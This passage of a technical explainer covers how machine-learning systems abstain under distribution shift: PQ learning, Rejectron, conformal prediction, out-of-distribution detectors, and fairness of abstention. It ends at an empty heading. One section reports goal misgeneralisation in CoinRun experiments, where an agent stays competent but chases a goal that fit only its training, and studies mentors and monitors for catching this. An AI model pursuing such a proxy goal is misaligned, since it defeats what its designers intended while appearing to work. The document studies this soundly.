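The learner receives n inputs from P with their correct answers and n inputs from Q without them. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. Two quantities measure its performance:

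- the rejection rate on training-like data, Pr_{x∼P}[x ∉ S]
- the error rate on test data, Pr_{x∼Q}[x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x)]

The learner succeeds if the sum of the two quantities is at most ε, and it must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ for every P, every Q and every rule f in a known class C. It could easily make one quantity zero by rejecting everything, or the other zero by answering everything.

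Rejections are counted on P, even though users care about Q, because no one can guarantee few rejections on Q, which might consist entirely of vases. Limiting rejections on P at least ensures that the system keeps working in the conditions it was trained for.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with intervals on a line. Suppose a lung scan yields one score between 0 and 100, and diseased lungs score inside a single unknown interval. The training scans include healthy lungs at 12, 30, 71 and 90 and diseased lungs at 42, 50 and 58. Every interval that fits these scans contains all scores from 42 to 58 and none below 30 or above 71. The learner can abstain on scores between 30 and 42 and between 58 and 71, answer everywhere else, and make no errors on any test data.

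The harder case is a new disease. Goldwasser and colleagues had COVID-19 in mind, which no scan from before 2019 could have shown. Now all the training scans are healthy, with scores at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. The diseased interval contains none of these scores, so it must lie inside one of the ten gaps, but the training data don't show which. Suppose that of 1,000 new scans, 400 score between 60 and 70 and no other gap holds more than 80. The learner abstains on scans in the crowded gap and answers "healthy" everywhere else. If the disease lies in the crowded gap, the learner makes no errors, and if it lies in any other, the learner misclassifies at most 80 of the 1,000 scans. The learner needs to see many new scans at once to do this, because a single scan at 65 would not stand out.

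With more data, the same method gives a trade-off between errors and rejections. If it has 10,000 healthy training scans and 10,000 new ones, and rejects every gap that holds more than 100 new scans, at most 100 of the new scans (1%) get wrong answers. Fewer than 100 gaps can hold that many new scans, and an average gap holds about one ten-thousandth of the training distribution, so the method rejects roughly 1% of training-like scans (somewhat more if the rejected gaps are wide). A lower threshold means fewer errors and more rejections. In general, an error rate of ε requires a rejection rate of about 1/(εn), and the two rates are equal when ε = 1/√n.

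### Rejectron

Intervals are simple enough to handle by inspection. For other classes of rule, Goldwasser and colleagues gave an algorithm called *Rejectron*:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled training data in the ordinary way.
2. Search the class C for a rival classifier c that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the still-accepted test inputs as possible.
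3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer with h on whatever remains.

The proof is short. The true rule f is in C and agrees with h on the training data, so step 2 can always choose it. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, step 2 could find f, or a classifier that disagrees with h even more, and the algorithm would not stop. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. No round rejects a training input, and a region that a few classifiers can describe and that contains none of the n training inputs is very unlikely to contain much of P.

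The rules "broken vases matter" and "broken vases don't matter" both fit the coffee robot's training data. If vases appear often enough among the test inputs, Rejectron will find that the rules disagree and the robot will abstain. But if C contains only rules that ignore vases, Rejectron will find no disagreement and the robot will carry on. The guarantee assumes that the true rule is in C, so someone has to choose a class rich enough to contain it. The drone can also hit every crane and still satisfy the definition if a crane appears in only one flight in 10,000 and ε is 1%.

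How much data this takes depends on the *VC dimension* d of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. For intervals d is 2, because an interval can pick out either, both or neither of two points, but can't pick out the outer two of three. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron's error rate on Q is at most 2ε* and its rejection rate on P at most ε*, where

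ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals, with a million labelled examples and δ = 1%, the theorem gives at most 3.1% errors and 1.5% rejections. A modern vision network could plausibly have a VC dimension of 100 million, and the bound would then exceed 100% even with a billion labelled examples, which makes it too loose to use. Looking for disagreement among models that fit the training data can still be useful for such a network.

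Up to logarithmic factors, ε* shrinks as √(d/n). When the training and test distributions are the same, the error rate of ordinary learning shrinks faster, as d/n. Reaching 1% therefore takes on the order of 100d examples with ordinary learning and 10,000d with PQ learning. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the √(d/n) rate in general. For every d, there is a class of rules, with a fixed P and Q, on which every learner's expected errors plus rejections are at least a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test data.

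They tested a simplified version of Rejectron on handwriting. The training set had 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters, and half of each test set was more images of the same kind. The other half was capitals in one test set and near-copies of eight misread letters in the other, with 3,000 copies per letter. The copies imitated a spammer who finds one picture that gets past a filter and sends it repeatedly. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides what to reject without looking at test data, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals and 76.8% on the set with copies. The simplified Rejectron trained a second classifier to tell test images from training images and rejected those that were clearly test images. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on the images it accepted in both test sets and rejected few images of the kind it was trained on.

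### How much will the system reject?

PQ learning limits rejections on Q only indirectly, through the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, |P − Q|_TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. This is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. It is also the share of inputs that someone would have to replace to turn a sample from P into a sample from Q, which gives the bound almost at once:

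rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + |P − Q|_TV.

If the system rejects 1% of training-like inputs and the distance between the training and test distributions is 0.2, it rejects at most 21% of test inputs. The limit falls to 3% of all test inputs if we count only rejected inputs that are no more than three times as common in testing as in training.

When P and Q are disjoint, the distance between them is 1 and the bound allows the system to reject everything. That is the right outcome for a robot surrounded by vases. The robot makes no errors, but it also doesn't make the coffee, and its safety depends on what happens after it abstains.

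The bound does not force the system to reject everything. Suppose that lung scores are whole numbers, and that the training scans have only even scores and the test scans only odd ones, so the two distributions are disjoint. If the training scans at 42 and 44 are diseased, every interval that fits the data also labels 43 as diseased. Only the scores next to the two ends of the interval are in doubt. Rejectron rejects inputs because the rules that fit the data disagree on them, not because they are new, so it allows some out-of-distribution generalisation. A narrower class C allows more, but is more likely to leave out the true rule.

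Combining errors and abstentions into a single loss avoids the √(d/n) rate. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) assigns a fixed loss of α to each abstention and 1 to each error. Its learner chooses when to abstain by minimising its worst-case loss over all classifiers that fit the training data. The expected loss is at most α·|P − Q|_TV + 2d log₂(3n)/n. With α = 0.1 and a distance of 0.3, the first term is 0.03, and the second shrinks at the fast rate of ordinary learning. The faster rate is possible because the paper gives no separate guarantee about rejections on P. However, someone must choose α, and the same value applies to every case.

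A simpler policy is to abstain whenever the training data leave the answer undetermined. Kalai and Kanade point out that this can mean abstaining on every test input, even when the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. If the class of rules is flexible, then for almost any new input, some rule in the class fits the training data but gets that input wrong.

### Rejecting the whole test set

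Steps 1 and 2 of Rejectron both need a subroutine that finds the classifier in C with the fewest errors on any set of examples, including contradictory ones. For many simple classes, this problem is computationally intractable. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) makes the task easier by letting the learner accept or reject the test set only as a whole. If the learner accepts, its classifier must, with high probability, have an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution. If the training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the learner must accept with high probability.

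One of their methods computes averages over the test inputs, such as the mean of each feature and of products of several features, and rejects the test set if any average differs noticeably from its training value. For suitable classes of rule, matching averages are enough to prove that a classifier that did well in training will do well on the test set. Another method suits *halfspaces*, rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. It locates the boundary very precisely from the training data, then checks that few test inputs lie so close to it that the remaining uncertainty about its position could change their classification. These methods are efficient for several classes of rule when the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, and they assume nothing about the test inputs. But Klivans and colleagues also found classes for which certifying a classifier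 takes far more computation than learning it.

The drawback is that a whole-set learner must accept or reject the test set as a whole. If 50 of a hospital's 1,000 scans come from a new machine, a PQ learner may reject those 50, while a whole-set learner may reject all 1,000. The first whole-set algorithms could also reject a test set over a minute shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) introduced the first versions that accept moderate shifts, along with the first efficient PQ learners for standard training distributions.

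In one important sense, rejecting everything at once is no easier than choosing individual inputs to reject. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves, without assuming anything about the distributions, that any efficient whole-set learner can be turned into an efficient PQ learner. When the whole-set learner rejects, it has detected a difference between training and test inputs. The conversion uses that difference to split the inputs into regions, then runs the learner again on each. It ends up accepting some regions and rejecting those that contain almost only test inputs. It can ignore regions that contain almost only training inputs, since few test inputs will land there.

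The result suggests that both models are intractable when the training distribution is arbitrary, because PQ learning was already believed to be, even for halfspaces. Efficient guarantees therefore need assumptions about the training data or some extra source of information. The same work showed that label queries are one such source. If the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set, it can PQ-learn halfspaces efficiently with no assumptions about either distribution.

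### Stopping a policy partway

A classifier can abstain on one scan and go on to the next, but a robot's decisions depend on each other, and by the time it recognises trouble it may already be on an icy bend. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extended PQ learning to such sequences of decisions with an algorithm called *SeqRejectron*. The learner imitates an expert, such as a human driver. It has recordings of every situation and action from the expert in the training environment, but only the situations from the new environment, as in dashcam footage without the steering commands.

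The learner returns a *policy*, which selects an action in each situation, and a rule for when to stop. The rule should stop the policy in at most a small fraction ε of runs in the training environment. In the new environment, the policy's *regret*, which is how much more loss it incurs before stopping than the expert would have, should also be at most ε.

For deterministic policies, SeqRejectron collects all the available policies that match the expert's action at every step of the training recordings. It picks one of them to act and a small set of others as *validators*. The chosen policy acts until any validator would take a different action, then stops. The expert's own policy is in this collection, but the training recordings don't identify it. So whichever policy is the expert's, on nearly all runs at least one validator must differ from the chosen policy no later than the expert would.

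A small set of validators is enough, by a symmetry argument. If K validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same pool of policies, each of the K + 1 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the driving policy, so the challenger is strictly first with probability at most 1/(K + 1). With 99 validators, that is 1%. A standard result from game theory extends this from a random challenger to every possible one. The argument doesn't depend on the length of a run. Applying Rejectron separately at every step would require about H² times as many recordings for runs of H steps, or a million times as many for 1,000 steps. SeqRejectron avoids that factor if the total cost of a run stays bounded and the policy uses the same parameters at every step.

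Experts who sometimes vary their actions are harder to imitate. Two policies may then differ slightly at every step without clearly disagreeing at any one step, so the algorithm adds up the differences and stops when the total passes a threshold. The amount of data needed grows from the order of 1/ε² to at least 1/ε³. At ε = 1%, that is an increase from ten thousand to a million, ignoring constants and the size of the policy class.

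Goel and colleagues tested this version with three validators on a simulated moon lander that learned from 30 flights in still air and then flew in wind. In still air, the lander seldom handed control to the expert, but it did so much more often in wind. As they raised the threshold, handovers became rarer and performance fell towards that of the unaided policy. They replaced the construction from the proof with a faster heuristic, so the experiment supports the general idea more than the theorem.

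### Unlabelled test data

All these guarantees require a sample of the new conditions before the system acts in them. Kalai and Kanade (2021) state in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that PQ learning provably requires both this sample and the option to abstain. Some uses can easily supply the sample. A hospital can process a day's scans together, and a platform can run an image filter overnight and block pictures afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues add that noticing a cluster of strange scans is valuable even weeks later.

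A drone approaching the first crane on its route has no such sample. Practical detectors usually have to assess one input at a time, without the evidence that made the 400 scans between 60 and 70 suspicious. SeqRejectron requires even more, because its sample has to come from the expert working in the new environment. Somebody must already be driving there safely, which is realistic for a new city but not for a new kind of emergency.

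### An unchanged labelling rule

The basic theorems also assume that the correct rule is the same in training and in use, and that some rule in C fits it perfectly. Small departures from these assumptions weaken the guarantees considerably. Suppose the best rule in C is wrong on 2% of training inputs and 2% of test inputs. Without a shift, ordinary learning could get close to a 2% error rate. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that under arbitrary shift, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below √(η/8), where η is the best rule's error rate. When η is 2%, this bound is 5%. The guarantee they proved for Rejectron is far weaker, allowing 44% errors and 80% rejections even with unlimited data.

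Newer algorithms have better bounds. The algorithm in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly removes groups of test inputs that are much more common than the training data would predict. In the same example, if the training distribution is well-behaved, a system allowed to reject 20% of training-like inputs would have at most about 22% errors, which is still far more than a hospital would accept.

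No refinement of this kind can deal with concept shift, because unlabelled data contain no sign that the right answers have changed. The bound of Chandrasekaran and colleagues includes the best shared rule's error rate on the test data as an added term. If a change in the law makes that rule wrong on 30% of images, the bound is at least 30%.

### Stopping at no cost

SeqRejectron's basic guarantee measures the learner's regret against the expert only up to the point where the learner stops. If a car stops in the fast lane of a motorway, whatever happens next adds nothing to the regret. Stops have to be rare only in the training environment, so in the new one the guarantee would permit a car to stop every time, wherever it was.

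Goel and colleagues recognise the problem and analyse a second measure, in which the expert takes over at the stop and the full cost of the run counts. If a learner hands over a car already in a skid, the crash counts against it. They prove guarantees for this measure too, and the bounds are better than those for stopping alone when the expert's results vary little from run to run. The measure assumes an expert who is always ready to take over and does so without delay. Other theorems cover systems that ask a mentor for help before they act. Kalai and Kanade's fixed cost α has a similar limitation, because the cost of abstaining depends on the situation and may be a few minutes of a radiologist's time in one case and a missed emergency in another.

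### Who is rejected

A system can satisfy the definition of PQ learning and still refuse to serve an entire group of people. Suppose the group makes up 0.5% of the training data and 30% of users. Rejecting all of them adds only 0.5 percentage points to the rejection rate on P, which is within a limit of 1%, but leaves 30% of users without an answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues write that nobody should use PQ learning, their own method, for tasks like classifying gender from photographs of faces, because unequal rejection can itself do harm. Commercial products for this task had proved highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because the developers had trained them on light-skinned ones. Goldwasser and colleagues would rather see developers collect more diverse data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not use machine learning at all. They also worry that the option to abstain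 gives developers an excuse not to collect representative data, and that a system may refuse to answer for members of a group even when its answers would have been correct.

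## How does a system recognise that it is likely to be wrong?

Most deployed systems can't wait for the batch of unlabelled test inputs that PQ learning requires, so they score each input as it arrives and abstain when the score crosses a threshold. If the score were the true probability that the system's answer is right, choosing the threshold would take only simple arithmetic.

### Chow's rule

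Suppose that a wrong answer costs L, an abstention costs F and a right answer costs nothing. If the model's most likely answer is right with probability p, giving that answer costs (1 − p)L on average. This is less than F when

p > 1 − F/L.

Under Chow's rule, a system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − F/L, where L is the loss from an error and F is the loss from an abstention. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as an abstention (L = 1,000 and F = 1), the threshold is 99.9%. A model that answers everything and is right 99% of the time would have an average loss of 10 per input, ten times that of a system that never answers. But when F is more than half of L, a classifier with two possible answers should never abstain, because one of them is always at least 50% likely to be right.

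Applying the rule requires knowing only whether p is above the threshold, not the exact value of p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of F/L = 0.2, where the decision is the same whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96, since both are above 0.8. In the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the cost of abstaining can vary by input, so a drone could have a lower threshold over a motorway, where landing is dangerous, than over an empty field.

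A threshold of 99.9% is hard to check. An engineer would have to test about 3,000 answers above the threshold, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. Even then, the result would apply only in conditions like those of the test.

### Confidence under shift

Chow's derivation assumed that the true probabilities are known, but a real system has to estimate them. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far from the true values. The rule needs a *calibrated* model, one whose confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

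A calibrated model can lose its calibration when the inputs shift. A classifier computes a number z_k, called a *logit*, for each possible answer k, and converts the logits to probabilities with the *softmax* function, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). With two possible answers, logits of 2 and 1 give the leading answer a probability of 73%. If an unfamiliar input makes both logits four times as large, the probability rises to 98%, though the answer may be no more likely to be right.

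Suppose that when a drone's vision model is 99.95% confident, it is right 99.95% of the time by day but only 97% of the time at night. If a wrong answer incurs a loss of L = 1,000 and abstaining incurs a loss of F = 1, the expected loss from answering is 0.5 by day and 30 at night. The drone still answers at night because it applies Chow's rule to the model's stated confidence, which is unchanged. Engineers could recalibrate the model with labelled night images, but they have no labelled images for a shift they did not foresee.

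No known method of estimating uncertainty is immune to distribution shift. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) cites a large comparison by Ovadia and colleagues in which the estimates from every method got steadily worse as the shift grew. Groups of networks generally did best.

Badly calibrated confidence can still be useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut) describes a hypothetical model whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. A threshold of 0.85 would catch every error, but finding that threshold requires labelled data, and a distribution shift can change it.

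### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee that holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong. The system returns a set of possible answers, and the guarantee concerns how often the set includes the correct one. In its simplest form the method has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each one, compute the score 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer.
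3. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, and let q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new input, return every answer for which 1 − p is at most q.

With 99 examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. The new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so with probability at least 90% it is no larger than q and the set contains the correct answer. A poor model makes the sets larger but does not weaken this guarantee. A robot could act when the set contains a single answer and defer to a person otherwise.

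The argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the 99 examples and the new one is equally likely. The guarantee does not hold for a drone that flies at night with a q computed from daytime images. Under covariate shift, engineers can restore the guarantee by weighting the examples, provided they know how much more or less common each kind of input has become and the examples include every kind.

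Even without a shift, the guarantee only holds on average. If a tenth of a drone's images are taken at night, it could meet a 90% target with sets that contain the correct answer for 95% of day images but only 45% of night images. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the sets on which the robot acts. Suppose 80% of sets contain a single answer and the other 20% list every possible answer. The long sets always contain the correct answer, so only 87.5% of the single answers need to be right for the total to reach 90%. Guaranteeing the 0.1% failure rate used to illustrate Chow's rule takes at least 999 examples, because with fewer the method has to return every possible answer every time.

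### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Since neither method stays reliable under a shift, engineers add scores meant to pick out unfamiliar inputs. The table lists five common ones. In it, φ(x) is the list of features that a network computes from input x, μ_c is the average of those features over training examples of class c, Σ is the covariance of the features, v_k is the share of networks in a group that choose answer k, and x̂ is a reconstruction of x.

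| Detector | Score | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max_k p_k | Low |
| Energy | −log Σ_k exp(z_k) | High |
| Feature distance (Mahalanobis) | min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) | High |
| Ensemble disagreement | −Σ_k v_k log v_k | High |
| Reconstruction error | ‖x − x̂‖² | High |

The *maximum softmax probability* is the model's confidence in its answer. It requires no extra computation, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as still highly competitive with more elaborate scores.

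*Energy* uses information that the softmax discards. Logits of 10 and 8 give the leading answer a probability of 88%, and so do logits of 2 and 0, because the softmax depends only on the difference between them. The second pair is much lower, which may mean that the network detected little evidence for either answer. The energies are −10.1 and −2.1 respectively, so a threshold on energy can separate the two cases.

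*Feature distance* measures how far the input's features lie from those of the nearest class, without using the model's answer. The Mahalanobis version measures this distance in units of the features' usual spread. For example, if brightness varies a lot among training images of power lines but line thickness hardly varies, an unusual thickness adds much more to the score than an equally large difference in brightness.

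An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. They should agree where the training data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. If five networks all give the same answer, the disagreement score is 0, and if they split three to two it is 0.67. Five networks take about five times the computing power of one, and they can all make the same mistake, particularly if they were trained on the same photographs of cows on grass.

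Ginsberg and colleagues adapted Rejectron's search for rival classifiers to modern networks. If the rivals can disagree with the original classifier more often on a batch of new inputs than on unseen inputs from the training distribution, the original's answers on the new batch are probably unreliable. The test can work with as few as ten new inputs, but it assesses the batch as a whole rather than each input.

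*Reconstruction* uses a second network, trained to compress familiar images into a short list of numbers and rebuild them. The network should rebuild unfamiliar images poorly, but a plain grey wall is easy to rebuild whether or not the network has seen one. Models that estimate how probable an input is have a related weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues cite several studies in which such models rated unfamiliar inputs as more probable than familiar ones.

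### Measuring a detector

A *risk-coverage curve* shows how a system's error rate changes as it abstains on more inputs. Each point gives the coverage at one threshold, meaning the share of inputs the system still answers, and the error rate on those inputs. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 scans. If it abstains on the 200 with the worst scores and these include 70 of the errors, coverage falls to 80% and the error rate falls from 10% to 3.75%. A smaller area under the curve means a better ranking. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the accuracy-reject curve, which presents the same information by plotting accuracy against the share of inputs rejected.

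Most papers on detecting unfamiliar inputs report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not measure whether the model would have been wrong on either input.

The *false positive rate at 95% true positive rate* (FPR@95) describes a detector's performance at a single threshold, but papers define it in opposite ways. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) counts familiar inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) counts anomalies as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs that a detector flags when it catches 95% of anomalies.

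A detector can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR@95. *AOE* (2026) reports that on a standard small-image benchmark, where the unfamiliar classes resembled the familiar ones, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 88.0% and an FPR@95 of 48.2%. Depending on whether familiar or unfamiliar images count as positives, the detector would miss nearly half of the unfamiliar images or reject nearly half of the familiar ones.

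### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose that 1% of a drone's images are unfamiliar, and its monitor flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 images, 100 are unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged images, about 16%, are unfamiliar.

AUROC and FPR@95 don't show how often the drone will land unnecessarily, because neither depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) uses them partly for that reason, which makes sense for comparing detectors on test sets of different sizes. To work out how often the drone will land unnecessarily, an operator also needs to know what share of images are unfamiliar. If the share is one in 1,000, under 2% of the images the monitor flags will be unfamiliar. If it is 1%, the monitor would have to flag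 fewer than 1% of familiar images for half of its flags to be correct.

Still, a signal that is usually mistaken can be worth acting on. Suppose the model errs on half of the unfamiliar images and rarely on the others. A flagged image then has about an 8% chance of an error. With L = 1,000 and F = 1, the average loss is 80 if the system ignores the signal and 1 if it abstains. The low share of correct signals becomes a problem when abstaining causes a large loss or when the fallback can't handle 590 signals.

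### Detectors on recent benchmarks

Few detectors are as good as the monitor in that example. Rozumnyi and colleagues built their test from mistakes in ImageNet. Some of the 50,000 photographs in its validation set showed none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. Annotators checked the doubtful pictures and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes. The familiar and unfamiliar pictures in this test therefore came through the same process, whereas other benchmarks usually take unfamiliar pictures from another collection, and a detector may pick up on a difference in how the pictures were made.

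The team tried 21 detectors on classifiers trained for ImageNet. When set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the best combination, which used a network with seven billion parameters, also accepted 64.4% of unfamiliar ones. With an old standard network, the best detector accepted 80.2%. Even when the team added models that match pictures to text, every combination accepted at least 51%. A drone's monitor that performed that well would flag at most 49 of the 100 unfamiliar images in the example, and about 9% of the images it flagged would be unfamiliar. These pictures are unusually hard because people had already mistaken them for something familiar, and a crane may be easier to spot than a fish that resembles another fish.

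The results are worse for a task far from photography. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector given no examples of failure to learn from had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Distance methods did best, but even picking the best one for each setting gave an average AUROC of only 0.553. Using the detectors to decide when to abstain closed at most 37% of the gap between abstaining at random and abstaining on exactly the right predictions.

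Some methods predict a model's accuracy on a whole dataset instead of judging each input. One chooses a confidence threshold on familiar data and takes the share of new inputs above it as the predicted accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of this kind with 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most worked well on artificial corruptions such as added noise, which earlier papers had mainly used, but poorly on natural shifts such as new camera locations. A hospital could not safely rely on these methods to decide whether a model will work on its own scans.

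### Novelty is not error

Guérin and colleagues showed that even a perfect OOD detector misses errors on familiar inputs, so detecting novelty is not the same as predicting errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have had too few training examples for the model to learn it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the training set did cover, because engineers chose the settings that gave the best overall score. A detector has no basis for flagging that last sign as unfamiliar, although the car will misread it.

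Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the usual scores don't measure novelty either. Low confidence shows that no known answer is clearly the most likely, which also happens with a blurred picture of a familiar animal. Feature distance shows that the features are unusual, but a network learns only the features that help with its task. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on dogs. The training task hadn't required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the network's features for the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis score, which measures feature distance, had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

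In a larger network, most features are irrelevant to detecting any particular kind of unfamiliar image, and they add noise to the Mahalanobis distance. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those combinations, and a selection that improved detection on one set of images made it worse on others.

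They conclude that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is unsuited to detecting novelty. For error containment, that conclusion is too harsh in one respect, because a system should usually abstain on the blurred cat too. A score that doesn't separate ambiguity from novelty may therefore still prevent errors. The dog is the serious case, because the network may classify it as a cat with high confidence, and then the score is wrong under either definition of the task.

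Some monitors predict or detect errors directly. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes separate networks that learn from a vision model's past successes and failures to predict its next failure. Other monitors use the robot's location and withhold autonomy in places where pedestrian detection has gone badly before. Monitors can also compare sources, such as by checking whether an object seen by one camera is missing from another, or disappears from one frame to the next. Unlike a learned failure predictor, a consistency check doesn't depend on having seen a similar failure before, but it misses an object that goes undetected in both cameras.

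### Asking for help too late

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has produced a failure that detectors missed, called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but ran past the coin to the end wall. In a maze version, a mouse trained to reach a yellow line went to a yellow gem when the only line was red.

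As with the coffee robot and the vase, the training data fit both goals. Placing the coin randomly in some training levels made the agent more likely to pursue it. This is an example of the generalisation route.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested containment on CoinRun. The original agent was unchanged but could ask for help from a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. Five methods for deciding when to ask used the agent's uncertainty about which action to take, measured for example by the maximum softmax probability. Two more used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that draws a boundary around familiar data, applied to either the screen image or the agent's internal activations.

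Over 1,000 levels, every method did better than the agent alone. But none beat asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step, when the total amount was the same. Random requests did clearly better than the five uncertainty measures and about as well as Deep SVDD.

The uncertainty measures failed because they mostly led the agent to ask for help at the end wall, after it had passed the coin. Until then it was doing what had always worked, so its confidence stayed high. Random requests were spread over the whole level, and some came early enough for the mentor to lead the agent to the coin.

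To see how much better the timing of help requests could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels themselves. The controller given the screen image requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The controller given only the agent's internal values requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, and seemed to rely on ledges instead. They infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, no score computed from that state could have shown that the coin was in the wrong place.

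Plaut describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues in which the mentor, once asked for help, stays in control until the level ends. Two simple methods worked best: asking when the agent's confidence in its action was low, and asking with a fixed probability at each step. Ensembles and Deep SVDD did no better than deciding at random, with a suitable probability, whether to ask at the start of each level. The confidence method probably did better than in 2024 because a mentor called at the wall could now go back for the coin, rather than help with only a single step.

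Asking for help with a fixed probability works as a loose time-out. If the probability is 1% per step, the agent has a 40% chance of asking within 50 steps and an 87% chance within 200. It finishes most short levels alone and gets help on the long ones, where it has often missed the coin. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If touching the wall killed the agent, a time-out would often come too late. The experiments are therefore better evidence against the elaborate detectors than for asking at a fixed rate.

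Timing matters for other agents too. A drone, for example, needs an alarm before it reaches a crane. *OOD-RL-Bench* found that a detector can have a good AUROC, meaning that it separates normal from abnormal moments well, yet be slow to cross the threshold that triggers an alarm.

### Abstention and accuracy gaps between groups

Abstention can be unfair when a system refuses to serve a group. It can also make the remaining answers less accurate for a group that the model already serves badly. For example, when a patient has a collapsed lung but no chest tube, the model that finds collapsed lungs by detecting chest tubes may be confidently wrong. When it is right, the missing tube lowers its confidence, so its least confident answers for these patients are mostly right. In the invented figures below, the system abstains on the least confident fifth of answers for each group.

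| Patients | Right when it answers everyone | Right after abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 60 of 100 (60%) | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |
| All others | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 790 of 800 (98.8%) |
| Total | 1,010 of 1,100 (91.8%) | 832 of 880 (94.5%) |

Average accuracy improves, but the patients who most need a diagnosis get worse answers. A stricter threshold for these patients would not help, because it would discard more of their correct answers first. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* found a similar limit with photographs of skin lesions. The detectors' ability to spot foreign marks depended on the marks' colour, and changing the threshold did not remove this bias.

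Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found the same pattern on real image and text datasets. Abstaining on low-confidence inputs raised average accuracy but often widened the accuracy gaps between groups, especially where the training data contained spurious correlations, and it sometimes lowered a group's accuracy. When they trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention, abstaining improved every group's accuracy.

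## Does better detection make a model less accurate under shift?

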